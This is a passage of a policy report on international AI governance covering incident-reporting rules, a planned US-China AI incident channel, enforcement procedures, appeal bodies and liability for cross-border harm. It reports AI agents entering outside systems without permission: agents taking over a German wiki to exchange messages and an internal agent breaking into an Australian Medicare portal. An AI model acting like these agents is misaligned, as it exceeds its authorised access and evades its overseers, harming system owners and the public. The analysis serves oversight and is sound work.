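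OpenAI's other cases illustrate the uncertainty. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later filed the report, but that a Commission spokesperson would not say when. In the RubyGems incident, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) appeared. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI as saying that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use. This is partly true, but a company does not need a standard to warn the owner of a system its agents have entered.

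Companies may hesitate to report an incident if doing so could be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's reporting template makes clear that it is not one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Duplicate forms also make reporting harder, especially for a company dealing with an emergency. California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, and countries could similarly agree to accept a single international form.

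If the definition of a reportable incident is very broad, officials could miss an urgent warning among thousands of trivial reports. Developers could report any unauthorised access to an outside system immediately, and send only a quarterly count of failures they contained.

### The planned US-China incident channel

US and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings in New York before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as a separate agreement.

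The American and Chinese official texts use different names for the subject. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The governments probably mean the same thing, but an official should not have to guess whether the channel covers a mistake by an ordinary AI agent.

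EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists much of what was still missing on 17 November. The table's last column gives proposed terms to fill these gaps.

| Element | What the governments have announced | What would make it usable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a country's own models, with no definition | A short list, such as stolen weights or an agent inside the other country's government systems |
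| Staffing | Nothing | Named technical and diplomatic staff, on duty day and night |
| First warning | Prompt, with no number of hours | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Reply time | Nothing | Receipt confirmed within an hour; a first answer within a day |
| Next steps | Nothing | A call between technical staff, and a promise to preserve the logs |
| Other countries | Nothing | A copy of the warning to every affected state |

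In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is the best argument for the channel. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power grid, a call to explain that the agent had escaped from a test could prevent retaliation. But a government could give the same explanation to cover up a real attack, so the recipient would need evidence it could check, such as logs.

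Mismatched staffing has caused trouble before. For the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings. The arrangement did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this weakness in 1988 by opening permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. An AI channel would also be more likely to outlast the people who set it up if career officials ran it.

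### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows where delays occur. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

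| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check | 84 |
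| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have now been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive later apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

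Each existing rule starts its clock when the developer learns of the incident. Taking 12 August as that date, the latest deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Would it have required notice? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful: no clear serious harm, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | EU AI Office |
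| SB 53 | Almost certainly not, since nobody was injured | 27 August, if it had applied | California |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and its definition is similar to California's | 15 August, if it had applied | New York |
| Hiroshima framework | No | None | None |
| US-China channel | No: it did not exist, and Australia is not a party | None | None |
| A rule modelled on the nuclear convention | Yes, if its trigger included unauthorised access to a foreign system | Immediately on discovery | Australia and the authority |

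No existing rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Even the strictest would only have required a report to an office in Brussels or an American state, which might not have passed the warning on. The Paris Call of November would not have changed this, because its signatories only recognise the value of sharing such alerts. For now, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies decide how, when and what to report.

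A faster deadline would have solved less than half of the problem. Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, 29 while it knew and had not told Australia, and 9 while the news moved through the Australian government:

54 ÷ 92 ≈ 59%

Developers should therefore be required to monitor their agents as well as report breaches. A regime could require them to review the logs of any agent with internet access within, for example, seven days. With a 24-hour reporting deadline after that, Australia would have heard by 27 June instead of 10 September. Reviewing logs that quickly would be expensive, and automated monitors will miss some breaches, but a company that can run billions of tests can reasonably be expected to check which outside systems those tests connected to.

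Australia was responsible for the last nine days. A round-the-clock contact point, like those under the nuclear convention, would have been better for receiving the warning than an inbox that staff checked once a day. The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A notification rule should let the affected state delay publication for a short, fixed period while it repairs the flaw, after which the company should be free to publish.

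Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, possibly for security reasons. Other countries with similar portals would still benefit from at least a confidential copy of the findings. An Australian law could also bind OpenAI only for incidents within Australia's jurisdiction, and the next agent to escape may enter a system in a country without such a law.

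## Acting on breaches, hearing appeals and overseeing the authority

An incident report or an unusual meter reading shows only that something may be wrong. Before members cut off a country's access to chips, someone has to find out what happened, hear the accused and decide how to respond.

### False alarms and the right of reply

Suppose the authority checks 50 data centres four times a year, and each check of an honest site wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time. Even if every operator obeys the rules, the authority should expect:

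50 × 4 × 0.01 = 2 false accusations a year

Suppose one of the 50 sites is cheating and each check has a 50% chance of catching it. Over a year, the authority would expect two correct alarms from that site and about two false ones from the other 49. About half of the alarms would be false, even though each check clears an honest site 99% of the time.

The authority could wait for a second, independent test to confirm the first before it accuses anyone. False accusations would then fall to about one in 50 years. But the probability of exposing a cheating site within a year would also fall, from 94% to 68%, because the site would escape if either test missed it. The two tests also need different weaknesses. If a cryptocurrency mine's power use looks like training, a second power meter will probably produce the same false alarm.

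Asking the operator is easier than running most tests, because the operator may already know that the missing chips are being repaired or that the odd power pattern came from a weather simulation. But waiting for an answer gives a guilty operator time to delete its logs. The authority should therefore use the same message to request an explanation and order the operator to preserve its records.

### From suspicion to a technical finding

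If only states can start a case over a breach, friendly governments may stay silent and hostile ones may make accusations for political reasons. The authority's staff are more neutral, but they lack spies and satellites. Whistleblowers and members of the public may know things that neither states nor staff know, though many of their complaints will be mistaken. The founders could let staff open a case on information from anyone, and require them to give written reasons if they reject a state's request to open one.

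The authority should tell both the accused state and the operator which rule it thinks was broken, where and when, and what kind of evidence it has. Five days is a reasonable time for them to explain a training run that is still going on, and 30 days is reasonable for a discrepancy in last year's chip register. At a suspected secret site, inspectors should give notice only when they arrive, because an earlier warning would let the operator move the chips.

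Technical staff should then report whether they confirmed the breach, found no breach or could not tell. They should state how confident they are and publish any disagreement among themselves. If a state refuses access, the refusal should itself count as a breach, because otherwise a guilty state would always do better by keeping inspectors out.

### Who decides on the consequences

Experts can judge better than diplomats whether a cluster trained a model. But only governments can stop chip exports, and they will have to bear the cost of doing so. The authority's founders could let experts make the findings, and let governments choose the penalties but not change those findings. A government that wanted to protect an ally would then have to do it openly.

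The outcome of a vote on a breach depends on the voting rule as much as on who votes. If the rule is unanimity, the accused member or a single ally can block any penalty. A simple majority is easier to reach, but it may not include the countries that make the chips. How members count abstentions can also decide a case. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 had 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions. The 19 votes were 86% of those cast for or against, but only 54% of the Board's 35 members.

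Since 1995, a ruling by the World Trade Organization's (WTO) judges has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser can no longer veto it. Members can still block the appointment of judges, however. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. A government that loses at the first stage can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the dispute unresolved. An AI authority with a similar rule should let its judges stay in office until members agree on their successors.

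Consensus can also slow down penalties. The UN Security Council committee that keeps the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State decides by consensus. France noted in February 2026 that the committee had added only one name in three years, according to Security Council Report (2026), a group that follows the Council's work. Members may have proposed few names, so the figure does not prove that vetoes were the cause.

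### Which penalties bite

| Measure | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections at the violator's expense | After a mistake or a first offence | Deters little |
| Loss of votes and offices | Against a state that values its influence | Syria lost its vote and still hid its weapons |
| Restrictions on AI products | Against a state that needs foreign customers | Also hurts companies that obeyed the rules |
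| Loss of chip imports | Against a state that cannot make its own | Existing chips keep working for years |
| Visa bans and asset freezes | Against officials and executives with interests abroad | Each person needs a separate hearing |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes visa bans among its enforcement measures. None of these penalties would put much pressure on the United States. China is more exposed to a loss of chips, but will become less so as its own chip industry improves. The realistic penalty for either power is that the other stops restraining itself, which would also harm everyone else.

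Automatic penalties take effect without a political vote. A country that owes the United Nations two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, and regains it by paying enough of the debt. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had made the necessary payments by the Assembly's February 2026 meeting. An AI treaty could also penalize late chip declarations automatically, because a missed deadline is easy to prove. Disputes over training runs are harder to settle and need a hearing before any penalty.

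**Emergencies.** Sometimes the authority cannot wait for a reply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. The company disabled both models worldwide, and the department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the news outlet Rudaw. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that officials imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process.

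An emergency order may have been justified, since an attacker could have used the models while officials held hearings. But an international authority with this power would need to hear the company's case within days of acting, and its order should expire unless members renew it. Foreign customers also need a way to ask for an exemption, for example if a hospital depends on the model.

The timetable below is one way to put these steps together. The last column is there to stop a case from stalling.

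| Step | Day | Who acts | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and order to keep records | 0 | The authority's staff | The state that complained can go to the review panel |
| Reply | 5 | The accused state and the operator | Staff continue with the evidence they have |
| Second test or inspection | 15 | A different technical team | Staff report that they could not verify the site |
| Finding, with reasons | 20 | The authority's staff | The head of the authority explains the delay to members |
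| Choice of penalty | 30 | Member governments | Extra inspections begin automatically |
| Review | 60 days after an appeal | An independent panel | Members must vote again to keep the penalty |

### Global administrative law

In many countries, a national agency making a decision that hurts someone must give notice, listen to objections and explain its reasons, and a court can overturn the decision. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that international bodies now do much of the same regulatory work, often beyond the reach of national courts. They used the term global administrative law for the principles and procedures that make these bodies accountable, mainly openness, participation by those affected, reasoned decisions and review.

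They found such rules in scattered places and did not claim that a complete legal system existed. They also took seriously the objection that these are largely Western legal ideas, which might strengthen rich countries and the companies that can afford good lawyers. This is a real danger for an AI regime, because a frontier developer could appeal every finding, while a poor country might have no lawyer able to challenge one. Legal aid and limits on repeated appeals would reduce the imbalance.

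A dispute about shrimp shows what these principles mean for a system that certifies countries. An American law barred shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against how officials applied it. Governments seeking certification had no formal chance to answer objections, received no written reasons if they were refused and could not appeal. The United States improved its procedures and made its requirements more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body allowed the ban to continue.

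A government that failed certification by the proposed International AI Organization would have no way to challenge the decision. Under the reasoning in the shrimp case, that could make the resulting trade restrictions unlawful. A fair appeal process would therefore protect the government and make the restrictions easier to defend legally.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, discovered in October 2001 that the Security Council had put him on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. Nobody had told him what the evidence was or given him a hearing, and the UN had no court to which he could appeal. The European Union carried out the listing through its own regulation, so he challenged the regulation instead.

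A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could barely review a measure that implemented a Security Council decision. The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008. It ruled that any EU law must respect fundamental rights, even if the law implements a UN obligation, though it did not claim power over the Security Council. It annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review, and had unjustifiably restricted his property rights.

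The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons, received his comments and listed him again. He sued again, and won in 2010 and on appeal in 2013. By then the Security Council had removed him from its list, in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

The case shows a risk for any body that relies on governments to carry out its penalties. If an AI authority does not hear a company before ordering members to stop selling it chips, a national court may refuse to enforce the order. The company could then buy chips in that country while other countries still refused to supply it.

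The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for this sanctions list in December 2009, 15 months after the first Kadi judgment. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, could initially only present the arguments for and against removing a name. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can still use its veto.

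The Ombudsperson first asks governments for information, then questions the petitioner, usually in person, and finally sends the committee a report with a recommendation. The test is whether there is enough reliable information to justify the listing today, so a removal does not prove that the original listing was wrong.

The figures below come from a UN Security Council document (2019) and a report by a later Ombudsperson, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (Malanjum, 2025).

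| Period | Cases decided | Removed from the list | Refused | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to early 2019 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| From early 2019 to March 2025 | 31 | 15 | 16 | 48% |
| Total | 105 | 72 | 33 | 69% |

The 72 successful requests freed 67 people and 28 organisations from sanctions. The success rate may have fallen because people with the strongest cases applied first, although the figures cannot confirm this. The review clearly affected outcomes, since most of those who completed it were removed from the list.

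The Ombudsperson's office is less independent than a court. Its reports are confidential, so petitioners cannot read the full reasoning about their own cases. Governments do not have to answer the Ombudsperson's questions, and one state sent Malanjum nothing in the three cases he completed that winter. He also had to postpone an interview because the UN was short of money for travel, and the committee extended the case by two months. His resignation took effect in October 2025. An AI authority's review panel should have a separate budget that the officials it reviews cannot cut.

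### The World Bank Inspection Panel

Kadi could appeal because a decision named him, but people who live with the side effects of a decision usually have no right to appeal. In 1993 the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, set up an Inspection Panel for people affected by its projects. Two or more people can complain if they believe a project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own policies.

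The Bank's managers have 21 days to respond to a complaint. The three panel members then check whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate, and the Bank's board of directors decides. If the panel finds a violation, managers propose a plan to correct it. Since 2020, the two sides have also been able to try mediation. Panel members serve one five-year term and may never work for the Bank again, which removes one reason to please its managers.

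The panel received about 170 complaints in its first three decades and investigated roughly a quarter of them. Some complainants achieved a great deal:

- **Nepal.** Villagers and campaigners complained about the planned Arun III dam in 1994, in the panel's first case. The Bank withdrew its support the following year.
- **China.** After the panel criticised a plan to resettle farmers in a traditionally Tibetan and Mongolian area of Qinghai province, China gave up the Bank's money in 2000 and said it would pay for the project itself.
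- **Uganda.** Residents reported that workers on a road project had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled the funding in 2015, supported services for survivors and tightened its rules on contractors.

These cases also show the panel's limits. It can't order the Bank to pay anyone or stop a project. Its influence in Qinghai ended when the borrower left, and cancelling a road project doesn't undo the harm done to a child. The panel can show that the Bank broke its rules and can pressure the board to respond, but complainants depend on the board and the borrowing government for anything further.

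### Who could complain about an AI authority

An AI authority would need both kinds of procedure, one for those it accuses and one for those it fails to protect. In the table, the review panel is a small court whose members do not work for the authority. The complaints office investigates complaints, as the World Bank's panel does.

| Who complains | Example | Who hears it | What they could obtain |
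|---|---|---|---|
| An accused state | A faulty meter led to a finding against it | Review panel | A new test; a public correction; an end to the penalty |
| A developer or data-centre operator | An inspector copied its code | Review panel | Reversal of a decision; deletion of the copied material |
| Customers of a suspended model | A hospital loses a diagnostic tool | Review panel, within days | A temporary exemption |
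| People who may be harmed | Staff ignored warnings about a model | Complaints office | An investigation; a correction plan with deadlines |
| The authority's own staff | A manager punished an inspector for dissent | Staff tribunal | Reinstatement; lost pay |

Companies should be able to complain without their government's permission, because a government may put its relations with the authority ahead of a small company's interests. People outside the member states should also be able to use the complaints office. The office could order staff to reconsider a decision, but damages for harm caused by AI need a separate system, since the authority will rarely have caused the harm.

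Unlike the World Bank's panel, the complaints office should decide whether to investigate without asking the governing board. It should also check a year later whether the authority has carried out the correction plan, and publish its findings.

### Secret evidence

Much of the best evidence about a hidden data centre will come from intelligence agencies, which won't want to reveal their sources. But secret evidence can be wrong or invented. In March 2003 the IAEA found that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The agency could discover this only because the United States had finally handed over the documents.

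As a general rule, secret evidence should be enough to start an inspection but not to prove a breach. If a spy reports 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, inspectors can count them and show the accused state the count without mentioning the spy. The rule will sometimes fail, for example if the operator removes the chips before they arrive.

Where the evidence can't be replaced, the review panel has three main options:

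1. **Judges see it, and the accused gets a summary.** The EU court took this approach in its 2013 Kadi judgment. Officials may keep sensitive material from the person concerned but not from the judges, who decide how much weight it deserves.
2. **A cleared lawyer sees it on behalf of the accused.** Britain has used such "special advocates" since 1997. They can attack the evidence, but after reading it they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that detainees must at least know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.
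3. **Nobody uses it.** This is the fairest option for the accused, but it could let a real violation go unpunished.

By March 2025, after almost 15 years, the UN Ombudsperson had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. An AI authority should not have to negotiate access case by case. Its treaty could require any state that relies on secret evidence to show it to the panel, and the panel could ignore evidence that a state withholds. Any summary of secret evidence given to the accused should include the alleged place, date and type of work, because the accused cannot offer an alibi without them.

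### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

Review is worth little if the people judging a case depend on one of the parties. Governments, researchers and journalists have questioned the independence of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI since its members took office, even though it has no power to punish anyone.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the panel's basic rules. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term, but the resolution does not provide for public access to these disclosures. The UN must make donors' voluntary contributions public.

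The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish their procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

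Another concern is industry ties. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One is a senior director at Google DeepMind (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). The resolution left the panel's leaders to write their own rules of procedure, whereas a meeting of all member states sets the rules for the UN's climate panel, including those on conflicts of interest.

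After the panel's first report in July, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for not disclosing the amounts or conditions of its funding, although it named the funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund). They found no published declarations of members' interests. The report also said that no member endorsed every point, without showing where members disagreed, and it relied heavily on evidence from the developers it assessed. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this proved improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

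The United Nations' *FAQ* responds to part of this criticism by saying that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. But it also says that the UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give that office the role, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall because the office has its own policy aims.

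The question became more pressing on 21 September, when the panel published its first brief on a specific company's conduct. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also raises the graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

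A tie to a donor does not make the brief wrong, and its criticism of OpenAI hardly suggests that the company controlled it, but a rival's funder could benefit from such criticism. Readers could judge whether members' interests influenced the brief if the panel published those interests and said who had stepped aside from which discussions. The resolution also gives a company no right to reply before the panel publishes a brief about it, which mattered less when the panel only summarised research.

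There are several ways to handle experts' conflicts of interest, each with different drawbacks. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a committee that reviews them confidentially. Publishing declarations lets outsiders find conflicts that a committee might miss, but it gives members less privacy. The European Union (2025) says that members of its own AI scientific panel should be independent of any AI provider. The same rule would exclude the four company employees on the UN's panel, which would then lose their knowledge of how frontier models work. An AI authority could hear such people as witnesses but keep them out of the teams that write findings.

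Governments could also have a visible but limited role. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that experts write the main report and that a council of states review it and add footnotes. A state could then record its objection without deleting the finding. The same arrangement would suit an authority's inspection reports.

### Keeping the authority honest

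**Appointments.** The head of an inspectorate needs protection from powerful members. OPCW members dismissed José Bustani, the organisation's first head, in April 2002 by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The United States had campaigned for his removal, accusing him of mismanagement. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him his remaining salary and €50,000, but did not reinstate him. An AI authority's head could serve a single term of about six years, and members should be able to dismiss them only for serious misconduct that an independent tribunal has confirmed.

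If the authority relied on voluntary donations, a donor could threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Compulsory contributions are safer, but a large contributor can still pay late. The founders could limit each country's share to a fifth of the budget and set up a reserve equal to a year's spending. If the largest contributor stopped paying, the reserve would cover its share for at least five years.

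In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Most of the inspectors were government employees on loan to the UN. The commission that replaced theirs employed its inspectors directly, so that they answered to the UN. An AI authority should also employ its inspectors directly, log all access to confidential files, and let an outside investigator examine suspected leaks. If an inspector passes a site's secrets to their home government, the authority should tell the site's owner at once.

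**Outside evaluation.** The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an external body that evaluates and investigates UN agencies, could audit an AI authority's management, but it would need technical experts to judge the authority's inspections. These experts could hide a few harmless test violations at volunteer sites and count how many the inspectors find. They could also count how many findings the review panel later reversed, though a reversal rate of zero might mean either that inspectors are very accurate or that nobody can bring a successful appeal.

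The General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the scientific panel's mandate. An AI authority should face a similar review every five years, and the evaluators' report should be published beforehand. Its inspection powers should continue unless members vote to change them, because otherwise a state under investigation could end the inquiry by delaying their renewal.

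## Compensating people and states that are harmed

A successful appeal can reverse a decision, but it does not compensate a hospital that had to close. In a hypothetical case, a company in state A builds a model and runs it on rented servers in state B. An agent using the model breaks into a hospital software supplier in state C and deletes its data. Dozens of hospitals turn patients away for two weeks, some patients die, and the losses reach €3 billion. The sum is realistic, since a criminal attack on the American payments firm Change Healthcare in 2024 cost its owner about $3 billion.

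### Where each claim would stop

The hospitals could sue the developer in C, because courts usually accept cases about harm in their own country. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to prove that the developer's model caused the damage and that the developer had been careless. The logs that could prove this are in A and B, where a judge in C has no power to seize them.

If the surviving traces fit three companies' models equally well, each company is only 33% likely to be responsible. Civil courts commonly require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the hospitals could lose against all three, even if one of them certainly caused the damage. A developer could also argue that a customer gave the agent its instructions, or that the supplier had ignored a known flaw.

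If a company has no property in the country where it lost the case, the winner can make it pay only if a court in another country agrees to enforce the judgment. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes this easier among its members, but neither the United States nor China is one of them.

**A court in A.** The company's money and records are in A, and a judge there can order it to hand over the logs. But the judge may decide that C is the better place for a trial. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company in New York. The court sent the case to India in 1986, and Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had sought.

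The hospitals could also sue the owner of the servers in B. That would help only if the owner had ignored a warning or broken a licensing rule, since renting out computers is not careless in itself.

If the hospitals sued country A's government in country C's courts, they would face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts normally cannot try another country's government. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their own territory, but courts disagree about how the exception applies to software. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a claim by a man in Maryland who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrongdoing took place abroad. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed a similar claim against Saudi Arabia to proceed.

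C's government could avoid the immunity problem by bringing the claim itself, as one state against another. But the International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction.

No international tribunal hears claims for damage caused by AI. The complaints office proposed earlier for an AI authority could investigate the authority's staff but could not make a developer pay compensation. Oweke argues that differences between national rules make it harder for governments and companies to follow shared rules on responsibility when harm crosses borders.

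*From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting AI harms. It would use common standards to collect evidence from affected communities, journalists, trade unions and researchers. The record could help the hospitals prove that the same model had caused harm elsewhere, but they would still need a source of compensation.

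### When state A is responsible

International law does not automatically make a state responsible for what its companies do. A state harmed by an AI developer would have to show that the developer acted on the instructions of the state where it operates, or that this state failed in its duty of due diligence. That duty requires a state to make reasonable efforts to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states.

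A state harmed by an attack can sometimes win compensation without proving who carried it out, by showing that another state failed in its duty of due diligence. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court did not need to establish who had laid them. Similarly, if state A knew from tests that a model could shut down hospital networks and warned nobody, state C might win its claim without identifying the person who used the agent. Collecting compensation can still take decades. Albania did not settle its debt until the 1990s.

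If A had licensed, tested and monitored the developer carefully, C would probably lose its case, even though its hospitals would have suffered the same harm. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, wrote separate texts on preventing harm and on paying for harm that still occurs. The text on payment preserves claims for failure to prevent harm, so an injured state can pursue both.

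**The 2001 articles on prevention.** The text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* covers activities with a high probability of significant harm or "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The state where the activity takes place must:

- authorise it in advance, on the basis of a risk assessment;
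- warn the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information;
- wait up to six months for their reply before it decides;
- negotiate if any of them asks, weighing its own benefits against their risk.

If negotiations fail, the state may still go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account. It may withhold security and industrial secrets but must share as much information as it can. If the two sides have not agreed within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission. If one side refuses to nominate a member, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. The commission's findings are not binding.

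These rules suit a dam or a chemical plant, which threatens known neighbours. A frontier model could harm any country with an internet connection, so A would have to warn more than 190 governments and wait half a year for their replies. It would be more practical for A to notify an AI authority, which could respond on behalf of all its members.

The articles are also limited to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The patients' deaths are physical, but they resulted from deleted data, and A could argue that the articles do not cover running software. An AI treaty should state that it covers damage done through networks.

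Under the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, states should make the operator of a hazardous activity compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. They should also require insurance or another guarantee, set up industry funds where appropriate, and find more money if these are not enough. Foreign victims should have remedies at least as good as those of local victims, and access to the information they need for a claim.

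The operator is whoever was "in command or control" when the incident happened. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the operator could be the developer or the customer directing the agent. If the model was downloaded, the operator would probably be the person running it, who may be unable to pay compensation.

Both texts are only drafts and recommendations. In July 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no UN treaty based on the 2001 articles. But states have accepted binding compensation rules for two dangerous technologies, satellites and nuclear power.

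### Canada's claim for a fallen satellite

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground. The injured state does not have to prove fault, and compensation has no upper limit. The injured state presents its claim through diplomats, and if the two sides reach no settlement within a year, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

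In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. According to *After the Fall*, the search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, excluding interest and the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Negotiations began almost a year after the claim. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", in the words of the protocol reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*.

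3 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 50% of the claim

3 ÷ 14 ≈ 21% of the full cost

The Soviet Union did not expressly accept legal liability in the Cosmos 954 settlement. *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* considers the convention a reliable basis for settling such disputes, but treats this separate deal as a sign that states have never really used it. That may be too harsh, because Canada based its claim partly on the convention, which probably strengthened its position in the talks.

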